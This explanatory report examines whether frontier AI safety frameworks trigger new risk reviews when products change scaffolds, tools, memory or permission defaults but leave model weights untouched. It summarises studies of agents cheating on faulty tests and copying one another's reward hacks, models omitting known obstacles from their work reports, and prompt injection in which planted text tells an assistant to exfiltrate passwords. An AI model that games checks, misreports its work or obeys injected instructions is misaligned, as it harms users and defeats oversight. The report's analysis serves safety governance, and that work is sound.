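# Do frontier AI safety frameworks review product and scaffolding changes, or only new models?

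## What is a frontier safety framework, and what can change while the model stays the same?

A frontier safety framework is a public policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit the most severe risks from its most capable AI. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. In the first such policy, Anthropic (2023) made commitments only about catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

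Developers wrote these frameworks mostly for models, the trained networks that they build, test and release. But people use products built on those models, and a company can change a product at any time without training anything. Whether the frameworks then call for a new review of severe risks depends on how they work and on what the change can do.

### How the frameworks work

The frameworks share a common logic. The developer starts with a threat model, a plausible path from the AI's help to mass harm. For biological weapons, that path might be a person with basic scientific training getting enough advice from a chatbot to make a known pathogen. The developer then uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that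 tests advanced models, quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology. A model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

Testers then put expert-written questions to the model and sometimes run uplift trials, which compare how far people get with the model and without it. Weak testing would understate the danger, so testers also use good prompts and tools to bring out the most the model can do, a practice called elicitation. If the results come near the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. These are mainly tighter security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and measures that apply when people use the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared include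 conditions for holding a release back.

By METR's count, seven of the twelve policies contain every part of this outline. The other five state no intention to elicit full capabilities, and three of those, from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, also lack capability thresholds. The whole process also depends on a review trigger, which is an event or date that obliges a developer to assess risk again. METR found that the policies of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA contain nothing on the timing or frequency of evaluations.

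METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its policy that September, with a scale of "AI Safety Levels" loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks and to name the point at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Four more joined later. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve policies had been published by December 2025, including those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but some signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had none.

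The Seoul promises were voluntary, but legislators have since built on them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and part of the EU's AI Act to the company frameworks, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, add Illinois. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Companies also keep revising their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February 2026 or later, and OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five companies with fuller frameworks but still finds that they have "weak teeth", since some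 lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### Model, scaffold and system

A model is fixed once its training stops. By itself, a language model only takes in text and puts out text. To open a file or visit a website, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that lets it act. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, a near-synonym for scaffold.

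Every scaffold is built around a loop. The scaffold sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a finished answer or a call for a tool, such as "run the tests". If the model calls a tool, the scaffold checks whether it may run the tool, runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the job is done or a limit is reached. Barbaste and colleagues identify six other parts around the loop: the connection to the model, the tools, memory, permissions, the coordination of sub-agents, and a way to plug in extensions. Scaffolds vary greatly in size. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool, has about 100 lines of code and a single tool, while Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools.

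Scaffolds also change fast. Barbaste and colleagues examined eight of the eleven agents in April 2026, and when they re-examined them in July, they had to substantially revise three of their general observations.

Users interact with a system, which consists of the model, its scaffold, its safeguards and its access to data and accounts. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that the software, rather than the model, enforces permission rules. Instructions in a prompt can influence what the model attempts, but only the settings determine what the software allows. Two companies could therefore run identical weights but different systems if one required approval for every command and the other required none.

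The public texts differ on whether they cover models alone or also the systems built around them. The Seoul commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, refer to "models or systems" almost throughout and say companies should consider the context of deployment as well as the model's abilities. SB 53 requires a framework for a developer's "frontier models". Some thresholds depend on both the model and what it is connected to. In version 2 of OpenAI's framework, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in biology is to complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to tools and equipment. Whether a model reaches that level therefore depends partly on what equipment is available to connect.

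Anthropic allowed for scaffolds in its tests from the start. Under its 2023 policy, a model belonged at the third safety level if it already had the dangerous ability or could gain it through extra techniques costing less than 1% as much as its training. These techniques included scaffolding and tool use. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) therefore attributes the gap to timing, because developers test with strong scaffolds but repeat the tests mostly after training events.

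### One assistant, five changes

One example is a coding assistant that runs in a programmer's editor. It can read and edit the files of one project and run that project's tests, inside a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer) with no network connection. The programmer must click to allow each command, and nothing carries over from one session to the next. Each of the following steps is a product change, meaning a change to a deployed system that leaves its model's weights the same.

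The company starts by adding a web tool. Until now the assistant had only the project's files and what the model had learned in training. It can now fetch the manual for a software library that came out last week, or the public report of a new security flaw along with sample code that exploits it.

A month later, the assistant gets memory across sessions. The scaffold saves notes and puts the relevant ones back into the prompt next time. The assistant can leave a job on Monday and resume it on Thursday, with a record of which repairs failed and how to log in to the test server. OpenAI's Codex already goes further, with a memory store that the agent maintains itself, the most elaborate that Barbaste and colleagues found.

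With background execution, a job keeps running after the programmer closes the laptop, and a schedule or a new bug report can start one with nobody present. For example, Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes Martin Emde, an engineer at a customer company, who had started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December. Some of his jobs run unattended, including one that compiles daily notes from the team's code, chat and task-tracking services.

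Sub-agents are copies of the model that the main one can start, each with its own instructions and working space. A model can take in only so much text at once, which used to limit the size of a job. Now twenty copies can each read a different part of a large program at the same time while another checks their findings.

Finally, the company changes a default so that the assistant acts without asking. The assistant gains no new commands, but it can now run a chain of forty commands overnight, where previously it would have stopped at the first approval prompt and waited for a person to respond. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces a change of this sort, made in August 2026 for four of its subscription plans. Anthropic calls the mode for reviewing every action "Manual", but its value in the configuration file is still `default`, which reflects the older arrangement.

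### Capability, exposure and safeguards

A product change can raise capability, widen exposure or weaken a safeguard. Many changes have more than one of these effects, and each effect calls for different tests.

A system becomes more capable when it can complete tasks it used to fail. The web tool makes this possible when the system lacked recent information, and sub-agents do so when the task was too big for one copy of the model. Extra computing power can also have this effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training techniques and additional computing power at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. Background execution and sub-agents both let a product use more computing power on a task.

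Exposure is what the system can reach and how long it runs unattended. When an assistant works overnight, a mistake can spread for hours before anyone sees it, even though the assistant is no more skilled than it was in the afternoon. According to the same expert report, agents carry heightened risk partly because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. The web tool increases exposure because it brings in text written by strangers, which may contain hidden instructions for the assistant, and because private code can get out through it. With memory, a planted instruction can remain in the assistant's notes after the session that picked it up.

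A change weakens a safeguard when it removes a check that an earlier assessment relied on, or makes that check less effective. The web tool removes the protection of a sandbox with no network access. Sub-agents may weaken a filter that looks at one request at a time. According to the 2026 report, users can sometimes get harmful output by breaking a request into smaller steps, and a scaffold that divides up work routinely produces small steps. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can shift in either direction when only the scaffold changes. It also points out that current interfaces to models have one slot for standing instructions. Developers use that slot both for safety rules and for configuring the scaffold, so an edit for one purpose can interfere with the other.

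It can be unclear whether a change weakens a safeguard. Anthropic disputes that removing the approval box does, even though this seems like a clear case. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests, which the company reads as a sign that clicking can become a habit. In auto mode, an automated classifier blocks some actions instead, and Anthropic reports that this mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. The 97% figure is weak evidence by itself because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most of those requests were probably harmless and deserved approval. The comparison with manual review is better evidence, though it comes from the company that sells the product. Even if the comparison is right, exposure still grows with longer autonomous runs, which Anthropic presents as one of the benefits.

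This matters because framework thresholds mostly describe capabilities. If a developer changed the default so that the model acts without asking, then reran its biology or hacking tests, the scores might hardly change, since testers normally let the model act freely anyway. A capability-based review is more likely to detect the effect of a web tool than that of a new permission setting, regardless of which raises the risk more.

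### What ordinary product review covers

A change that gets no review under a frontier safety framework may still get plenty of other review. Large software companies commonly check a new feature in several ways before launch. Security engineers look for ways to attack it, which for the web tool would include hiding instructions on a page. Privacy staff ask what the memory stores, for how long, and whether users can delete it. Product and legal teams review reliability, the terms of use and what the company tells customers. A cautious company also releases the feature to a small share of users first and keeps a way to switch it off.

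Anthropic's 2023 policy described work on customer privacy, reliability, and harms such as misinformation and bias as complementary to its own commitments. A security review of the coding assistant would check whether an outsider could steal a customer's code through it, while a framework review would check whether the assistant now brings someone materially closer to a mass-casualty attack. Security work can help with the second concern, since a well-guarded tool is harder to misuse, but a privacy review won't reveal that a system has crossed a threshold for biological weapons.

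Companies publish little of this ordinary review. The auto mode announcement is unusual in giving safety data for a change of default, but readers can't tell from it what else Anthropic examined internally. The absence of a published evaluation therefore doesn't show whether a framework required one or what the developer's staff did before launch.

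## How much can a scaffold or product change alter what a model does?

Researchers measure the effect of a product change by keeping a model's weights the same and varying the setup around it. Measured capability gains range from undetectable to a score more than five times the original. Much of that variation depends on what the weaker setup lacked. Swapping one competent scaffold for another has made little difference in recent tests, but letting a model keep its own earlier reasoning has made a very large difference.

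### Compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure such gains on a single scale. They sorted the techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training into five types: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, solution selection (producing several answers and picking the best) and data generation. Raw scores are hard to compare because these techniques help with different tasks, and ten extra points may be much easier to gain on a maths test than on a coding test.

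Compute-equivalent gain is a common unit for comparing techniques that improve a model. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, to get the same improvement without the technique. Suppose a plain model scores 40% on a test, and another plain model trained with five times the compute scores 50%. If a search tool raises the first model's score to 50%, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

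Most of the techniques in the survey improved scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. They were also cheap, with fine-tuning typically costing less than 1% as much as the original training. That is within the limit Anthropic's 2023 policy set for such techniques.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and their unit is sensitive to the choice of test. On a test where plain models improve slowly with compute, a gain of a few points converts into a large multiple of compute. Some of the techniques, such as fine-tuning a model to use a web browser, change the weights, so the survey covers more than product changes. The models date from 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length before answering.

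### Software and hacking tasks

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, covers models released up to October 2025. It compares performance over time on SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering tasks, between the strongest model available at each point running in a minimal loop and the strongest model running in the best scaffold that anyone outside AISI had built for it.

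The gap between the better scaffold and the minimal loop was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Until then, even a new generation of models in the minimal loop had failed to match the previous generation's best agent, so a good scaffold improved results on this test more than a new model generation did. The gap narrowed in the most recent results. AISI doesn't commit to an explanation. Scaffolds may matter less for newer models, the benchmark may be nearly saturated, or scaffold builders may not have caught up with the latest models.

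AISI also ran a more controlled comparison on hacking tasks, with one model and two scaffolds. Its staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold on a separate set of practice tasks. They changed the tool for running commands, added known attack patterns to the system prompt and reorganised the agent for longer jobs. The success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that an unoptimised one needed, cutting the cost of the same attack ability to roughly an eighth. A company with a team improving its coding agent, or a well-organised group of attackers, could spend much longer than two weeks on such work.

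AISI also credits tools with a large effect in biology. Models with web search and bioinformatics software can find the DNA sequences needed to design plasmids, which are circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. AISI thinks this could cut weeks of work to days, mostly because the system can retrieve and combine information by itself, although the models still struggled to complete a design from start to finish. AISI's explanation of the cause is a judgement, which is weaker evidence than the hacking comparison.

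METR has mostly found no gain from changing the scaffold. It mainly measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR usually runs models in two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop. In Triframe, before each step, one copy of the model gives advice, several copies propose actions and several more rate them, and the scaffold carries out only the top-rated action. Critics suspected that these scaffolds understate what models can do in the commercial products that programmers use. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) therefore tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex and compared the results with METR's existing ones.

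The comparison used bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the same data that show how much a result depends on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors METR's own scaffold but isn't statistically significant. A shortage of tokens doesn't seem to explain these results, because raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

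The transcripts suggest possible reasons why the commercial products did no better. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes kept following a four-step plan after discovering that the plan had produced a poor solution. Companies built these products for users who check in and correct course, but METR's tasks run without a user. METR also acknowledges that its versions of the two products were rough and that a GPT-5 variant trained for Codex might have done better in that product, though METR doubts the time horizon would more than double.

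The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* disputes this conclusion. It attributes much of the recent gain in real-world ability to Claude Code and Codex rather than to better models, and faults METR for leaving them out of its tests. A reply beneath the essay, apparently from METR, points out that METR has tested both. It also accepts that METR's margins of error are large, so METR's comparison could miss a moderate gain. The essay's own evidence is weaker. It cites the excitement over Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but Anthropic released that model alongside a major update to Claude Code, so users could hardly tell which one had helped.

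METR also compared only scaffolds that could already run commands, edit files and work through a long task. The result therefore provides little evidence about how a model's behavior changes when it moves from a chat window to an agent scaffold, or when a new tool gives it access to information it couldn't reach before.

### When the scaffold discards the model's reasoning

The largest recent gains are on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by trial and error. The score depends on how few actions the player takes compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, used a plain harness so that it could compare companies' models on equal terms.

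OpenAI objected that this harness handicapped its models. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the record of moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI switched on two settings it already used in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, replaces an overlong history with a summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI put the average human tester's score at 48%.

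OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize then found the same pattern in its own tests of the next model, GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives the model's scores on games it doesn't fully publish, both with its standard harness and with a "Provider Adapter" that keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

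| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

When the harness kept Astra's past reasoning, the model nearly solved the benchmark at every thinking setting, even with no extra thinking. In the standard harness, which discarded that reasoning, it did better the more it thought, apart from an odd dip at "low". Heavy thinking apparently let it reconstruct part of the discarded reasoning. At maximum effort, the run cost about $26,000 in the standard harness and $17,000 in the one that kept the reasoning.

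ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code, and the model wrote its own software for each game. For one maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and it now reports standard and Provider Adapter scores side by side. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, but the provider's own settings are more informative for a safety assessment because they are closer to what customers use.

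### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's surroundings can change its conduct as well as its skill. The most thorough evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

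GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file that listed each teammate's previous submission and whether it was accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. The increase came from one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file cheated in 4 of 68 once the sentence was removed.

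Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. That contrast overstates the effect of the example, because the cheats came from live teammates and the sentence about acceptance already encouraged cheating. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw. Seeing one instead of none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

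Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So a change to the surroundings can greatly change one model's behaviour and leave another's unchanged, and a developer can't infer the effect on its own model from somebody else's results. One company's models also don't seem to be consistently less prone to cheating than another's, since Vaid cites other work in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

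Some of the experiments test precautions that companies could build into multi-agent products, such as having a second AI check the work. Vaid's AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected". The rejected cheat still showed them working code. Warnings from an honest teammate were more effective. With one cheater present, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. But a warning was much less effective if the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record. In that case 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

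Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating spread from a single planted cheater, rising from 11% in the first round after it cheated to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating stayed at 12%.

How long the effect lasts matters for products with memory. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a fresh problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the difference disappeared. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. These results are mildly reassuring about handover notes, but the notes in Vaid's study didn't accumulate over weeks of work, as a product's memory store would.

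All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. How often a first cheat appears in a real company's agents is still unknown. But the weights never changed, and the smallest intervention was one sentence in a prompt, an edit a product team could make in an afternoon.

### Instructions that make reports more honest

The same kind of edit can improve behaviour. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, a model might not mention that a missing file had blocked part of a job. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception". Part of OpenAI's remedy was a product change. It added instructions to Codex, which substantially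 reduced the omissions, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The improvement comes from Codex's system prompt rather than from the model. A company that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 would have to write similar instructions to get the same benefit, and OpenAI could lose the benefit in Codex by later rewriting the prompt. The wording of a system prompt is therefore a safeguard, though few people would think to list it as one.

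### Prompt injection and exposure

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. A language model receives everything as text, including the user's request, the developer's rules and the output of its tools. An attacker can therefore plant an instruction in a web page or bug report for the assistant to ignore its task and send the project's passwords to an outside address. If the model obeys, the attacker can use every tool and account the assistant can reach. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 against such attacks by putting hostile instructions in the output of connectors (links to outside services such as email or file storage) and other tools.

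The danger from hostile text depends on the product as well as the model. A coding agent with no network access mostly reads the project's own files, so an attacker first has to get something into them. A browser agent reads pages that anyone can write. An agent that operates a whole computer may encounter hostile text in an email, a document or a pop-up, and it can act in any open program. The same model could resist almost every attack as a coding agent and fail much more often when operating a whole computer, so a developer needs to measure the attack success rate separately for each product.

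A product change that exposes a model to more attacks raises the risk that one succeeds, even if the success rate per attack stays the same. If each attack works with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attacks works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With an invented rate of one in a thousand, that chance is about 1% for ten attacks and about 63% for a thousand. Giving an assistant a web tool or letting it run overnight raises n. Real attackers also refine what nearly worked, so assuming independence probably understates the risk.

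OpenAI ships its Codex agent with network access turned off and file edits limited to the current project. It expects disabling network access to significantly reduce the risk of prompt injection and data theft. But users can allow access to chosen sites, and the risk then depends on which sites they choose and how well the model resists attacks.

A model's score on a capability test is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with how often attacks from a public competition on agent security succeeded against them. It found almost no relationship, with differences in capability accounting for about 10% of the variation (an R² of 0.097). AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers prompt injection under "Robustness" and the severe-risk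 assessment in a separate chapter, "Preparedness".

### Is the capability gain shrinking?

The benefit of scaffolding is probably shrinking on ordinary software work. AISI saw its two lines converge during 2025, and METR found no benefit from commercial scaffolds in early 2026 and no major benefit in smaller trials with earlier models. A plausible explanation is that early scaffolds prompted models to plan, check their work and try again after a failure, and newer models do much of this unprompted.

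ARC-AGI-3 doesn't fit that trend so neatly. At maximum effort, the better harness multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 2.9 and GPT-6 Astra's by only 1.6, but it added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra. It also closed 29% of the gap to a perfect score for Sol and 96% for Astra. The two models played different sets of games, so these comparisons are inexact, but whether the harness's benefit shrank or grew between the models depends on the scale used to measure it.

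The value of good advice seems to be shrinking. A stronger model needs less help with how to work, so a scaffold that mainly supplies such help will add less each year. Access is different because even a very skilled model can't open a web page without a connection, and Astra could only partly make up for the loss of its own reasoning by thinking harder. A stronger model may even get more out of new access, as Astra did when it could run code and built itself a set of tools. Of the changes to the coding assistant, the web tool and memory mainly provide access, so their effects may well persist as models improve.

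### Memory, unattended runs and permission defaults

In comparisons that kept the model the same, results ranged from no detectable gain in capability to a score more than five times as high. The largest gain was Astra's, at low reasoning effort. Behaviour changed more in Vaid's experiments, where one model went from rarely cheating to almost always cheating, though another did not change. Exposure is harder to quantify because it depends on what input an attacker can get to the system and what the system can then do.

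None of these experiments varied the product features from which a reviewer could learn most about long-running agents. ARC Prize and OpenAI changed what a model could recall within one game, not over months, as a memory store that keeps information about a user would. Such a store might steadily improve the assistant's work or preserve a bad habit. Vaid's handover notes are the closest test, and they covered one handover.

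METR ran its agents without any human input and had no comparison group in which a person watched and stepped in. Its results therefore show how much a model can do alone, but not how many more mistakes get through without that person.

Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual review, two ways of checking actions, is the closest thing to a direct test of permission defaults. It doesn't measure how much more work people hand over once the approval prompts are gone. That matters because a system that makes fewer errors per action can still do more damage in total if it takes ten times as many actions.

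## What triggers a new review under Anthropic's policy?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for a new review when enough time has passed or when the company has a markedly stronger model. It has never listed a product feature launch as a trigger. The scheduled reviews used to cover such features indirectly, because Anthropic had to repeat its capability tests every few months in case better tools and scaffolds had made its models more dangerous. Since February 2026, the scheduled review has instead been a written risk assessment, which can rely on older tests.

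| Version | In force from | What calls for a new review |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Three to six months since the last Risk Report, a significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one |

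### Effective compute and the calendar

Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. A developer that learns to get the same result from a third of the computation has in effect tripled its compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which three times the computing power and three times the efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup".

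The 2023 policy required Anthropic to test for dangerous capabilities after each fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months. The three-month deadline covered improvements that compute doesn't measure, such as fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic also had to leave a safety margin: a model that passed its tests should still be safe if its effective compute grew sixfold, so that no dangerous ability could appear unnoticed between rounds of tests.

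Anthropic disclosed that in the policy's first year it had finished one round of tests three days late and hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. In version 2.0, it extended the testing interval to six months, arguing that the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. It also dropped the fixed margin because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large a margin should be.

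The six-month rule referred to accumulated post-training enhancements, which are gains from fine-tuning, tools, prompting or scaffolding after the main training run. Versions 2.1 and 2.2, released in March and May 2025, changed some capability thresholds and security requirements but kept the six-month schedule.

### How the old rule would have treated a scaffold

Suppose Anthropic finished a full assessment of a model on 1 January. In March it trains a successor with twice the computation and methods 1.5 times as efficient. Effective compute has risen by a factor of 2 × 1.5 = 3, which is below the threshold of 4, so the successor doesn't need a full assessment yet.

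That same month, the company gives the older model a web tool and sub-agents. Suppose that together they improve performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, a compute-equivalent gain of 5. The fourfold rule doesn't trigger a review, because the model's training hasn't changed and so neither has its effective compute. If Anthropic had counted the scaffold's gain as compute, the factor of 5 alone would have triggered one. If the successor gained as much from the same scaffold, its combined factor would be 3 × 5 = 15, although stronger models may gain less.

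The six-month rule would have led to an assessment by 1 July, and testers would have found the gain if they used the new scaffold. Six months of adjustments led to an assessment whether the gains were large or trivial, so customers could have used a scaffold launched on 2 January for almost six months before anyone had to test it. Under the 2023 policy, they could have used it untested for at most three months.

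### From repeated tests to Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that it might be unable to put the strongest planned safeguards in place without help from governments and other companies. The new triggers still refer to models, even though Anthropic also noted that large language models were essentially chat interfaces in 2023 but by 2026 could browse the web, run code, use computers and act over many steps, with each ability bringing new risks.

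Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the company's models and actions as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a Risk Report with each new model, because it already publishes a system card with the model's safety test results.

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed. For internal models, the policy covers only risks from automated research and from misalignment, meaning an AI system acting on aims its developers didn't intend. The policy doesn't define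 "significantly" with a number, so the company's judgement has replaced the fourfold measure.

The timing rules don't mention scaffolds, tools, memory features or permission settings. If Anthropic applied all five of the coding assistant's upgrades to a model it had already released and analysed, neither of the rules for separate analyses would clearly apply, because both depend on how a model compares with other models. Anthropic could still choose to publish an analysis, and the next Risk Report would have to cover the model either way.

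Even for a new model, it can be unclear when the duty begins. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the kind of single-model analysis that version 3 calls for between Risk Reports. Gentic.news reported an argument that the analysis came too late, because launch partners such as Apple and JPMorganChase had already been using the model for several weeks. On that view, giving them access was already a public deployment. The policy doesn't specify how many outside users make a deployment public.

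Anthropic revised version 3 four times between April and July. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for automated research. Version 3.2 allowed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request outside reviews. Version 3.3 refined the rules for separate analyses and narrowed a threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

Version 3.4 introduced the coverage date so that staff wouldn't have to add very recent changes to a report at short notice. The latest Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026 with a coverage date of 15 July, and the next is due by mid-February 2027. A feature launched on 16 July could therefore go almost seven months before a report has to cover it. Auto mode became the default for some Claude Code users in August, so that change falls in this gap, although Anthropic is free to include newer information.

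Version 3.4 was still the newest listed when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. The company activated part of the policy in November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story about fears over Anthropic's AI advances.

### Risks that depend on use

In Version 3, Anthropic's threshold for misalignment does depend partly on what people let a system do. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, as well as some capacity for independent action and deception. A company could bring a system closer to that threshold by connecting it to more accounts, without improving the model.

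Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) explicitly bases its assessment of sabotage risk partly on human oversight. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if people reviewed all of a model's work and the model couldn't reliably do complex technical tasks. It would consider serious sabotage highly plausible if models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight. Background execution and permission defaults both affect how much oversight there is. The report also covers Anthropic's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff can use.

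The rule closest to a use-based trigger requires a Risk Report to cover any internal model that Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Suppose staff had used an unreleased model as a coding assistant for months, then built a scaffold that let hundreds of copies plan and run experiments without human direction. The next report would then have to cover the model, even though its weights hadn't changed. The rule doesn't extend to customers' use of released models, which are in every report regardless of their scaffolds.

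The August report disclosed "Model 2", an internal Anthropic model that a rule covering only public launches would have left out. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic doesn't plan to release it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts it about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, the strongest Anthropic model available outside the company at the time, on Anthropic's capability index. Model 2 hadn't been through the full set of tests that a model gets before release.

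### The duty to report changed safeguards

When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy changes, usually in the next Risk Report. It must also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. The next report must cover notable changes and lapses, including temporary ones, and how they affected the overall level of risk.

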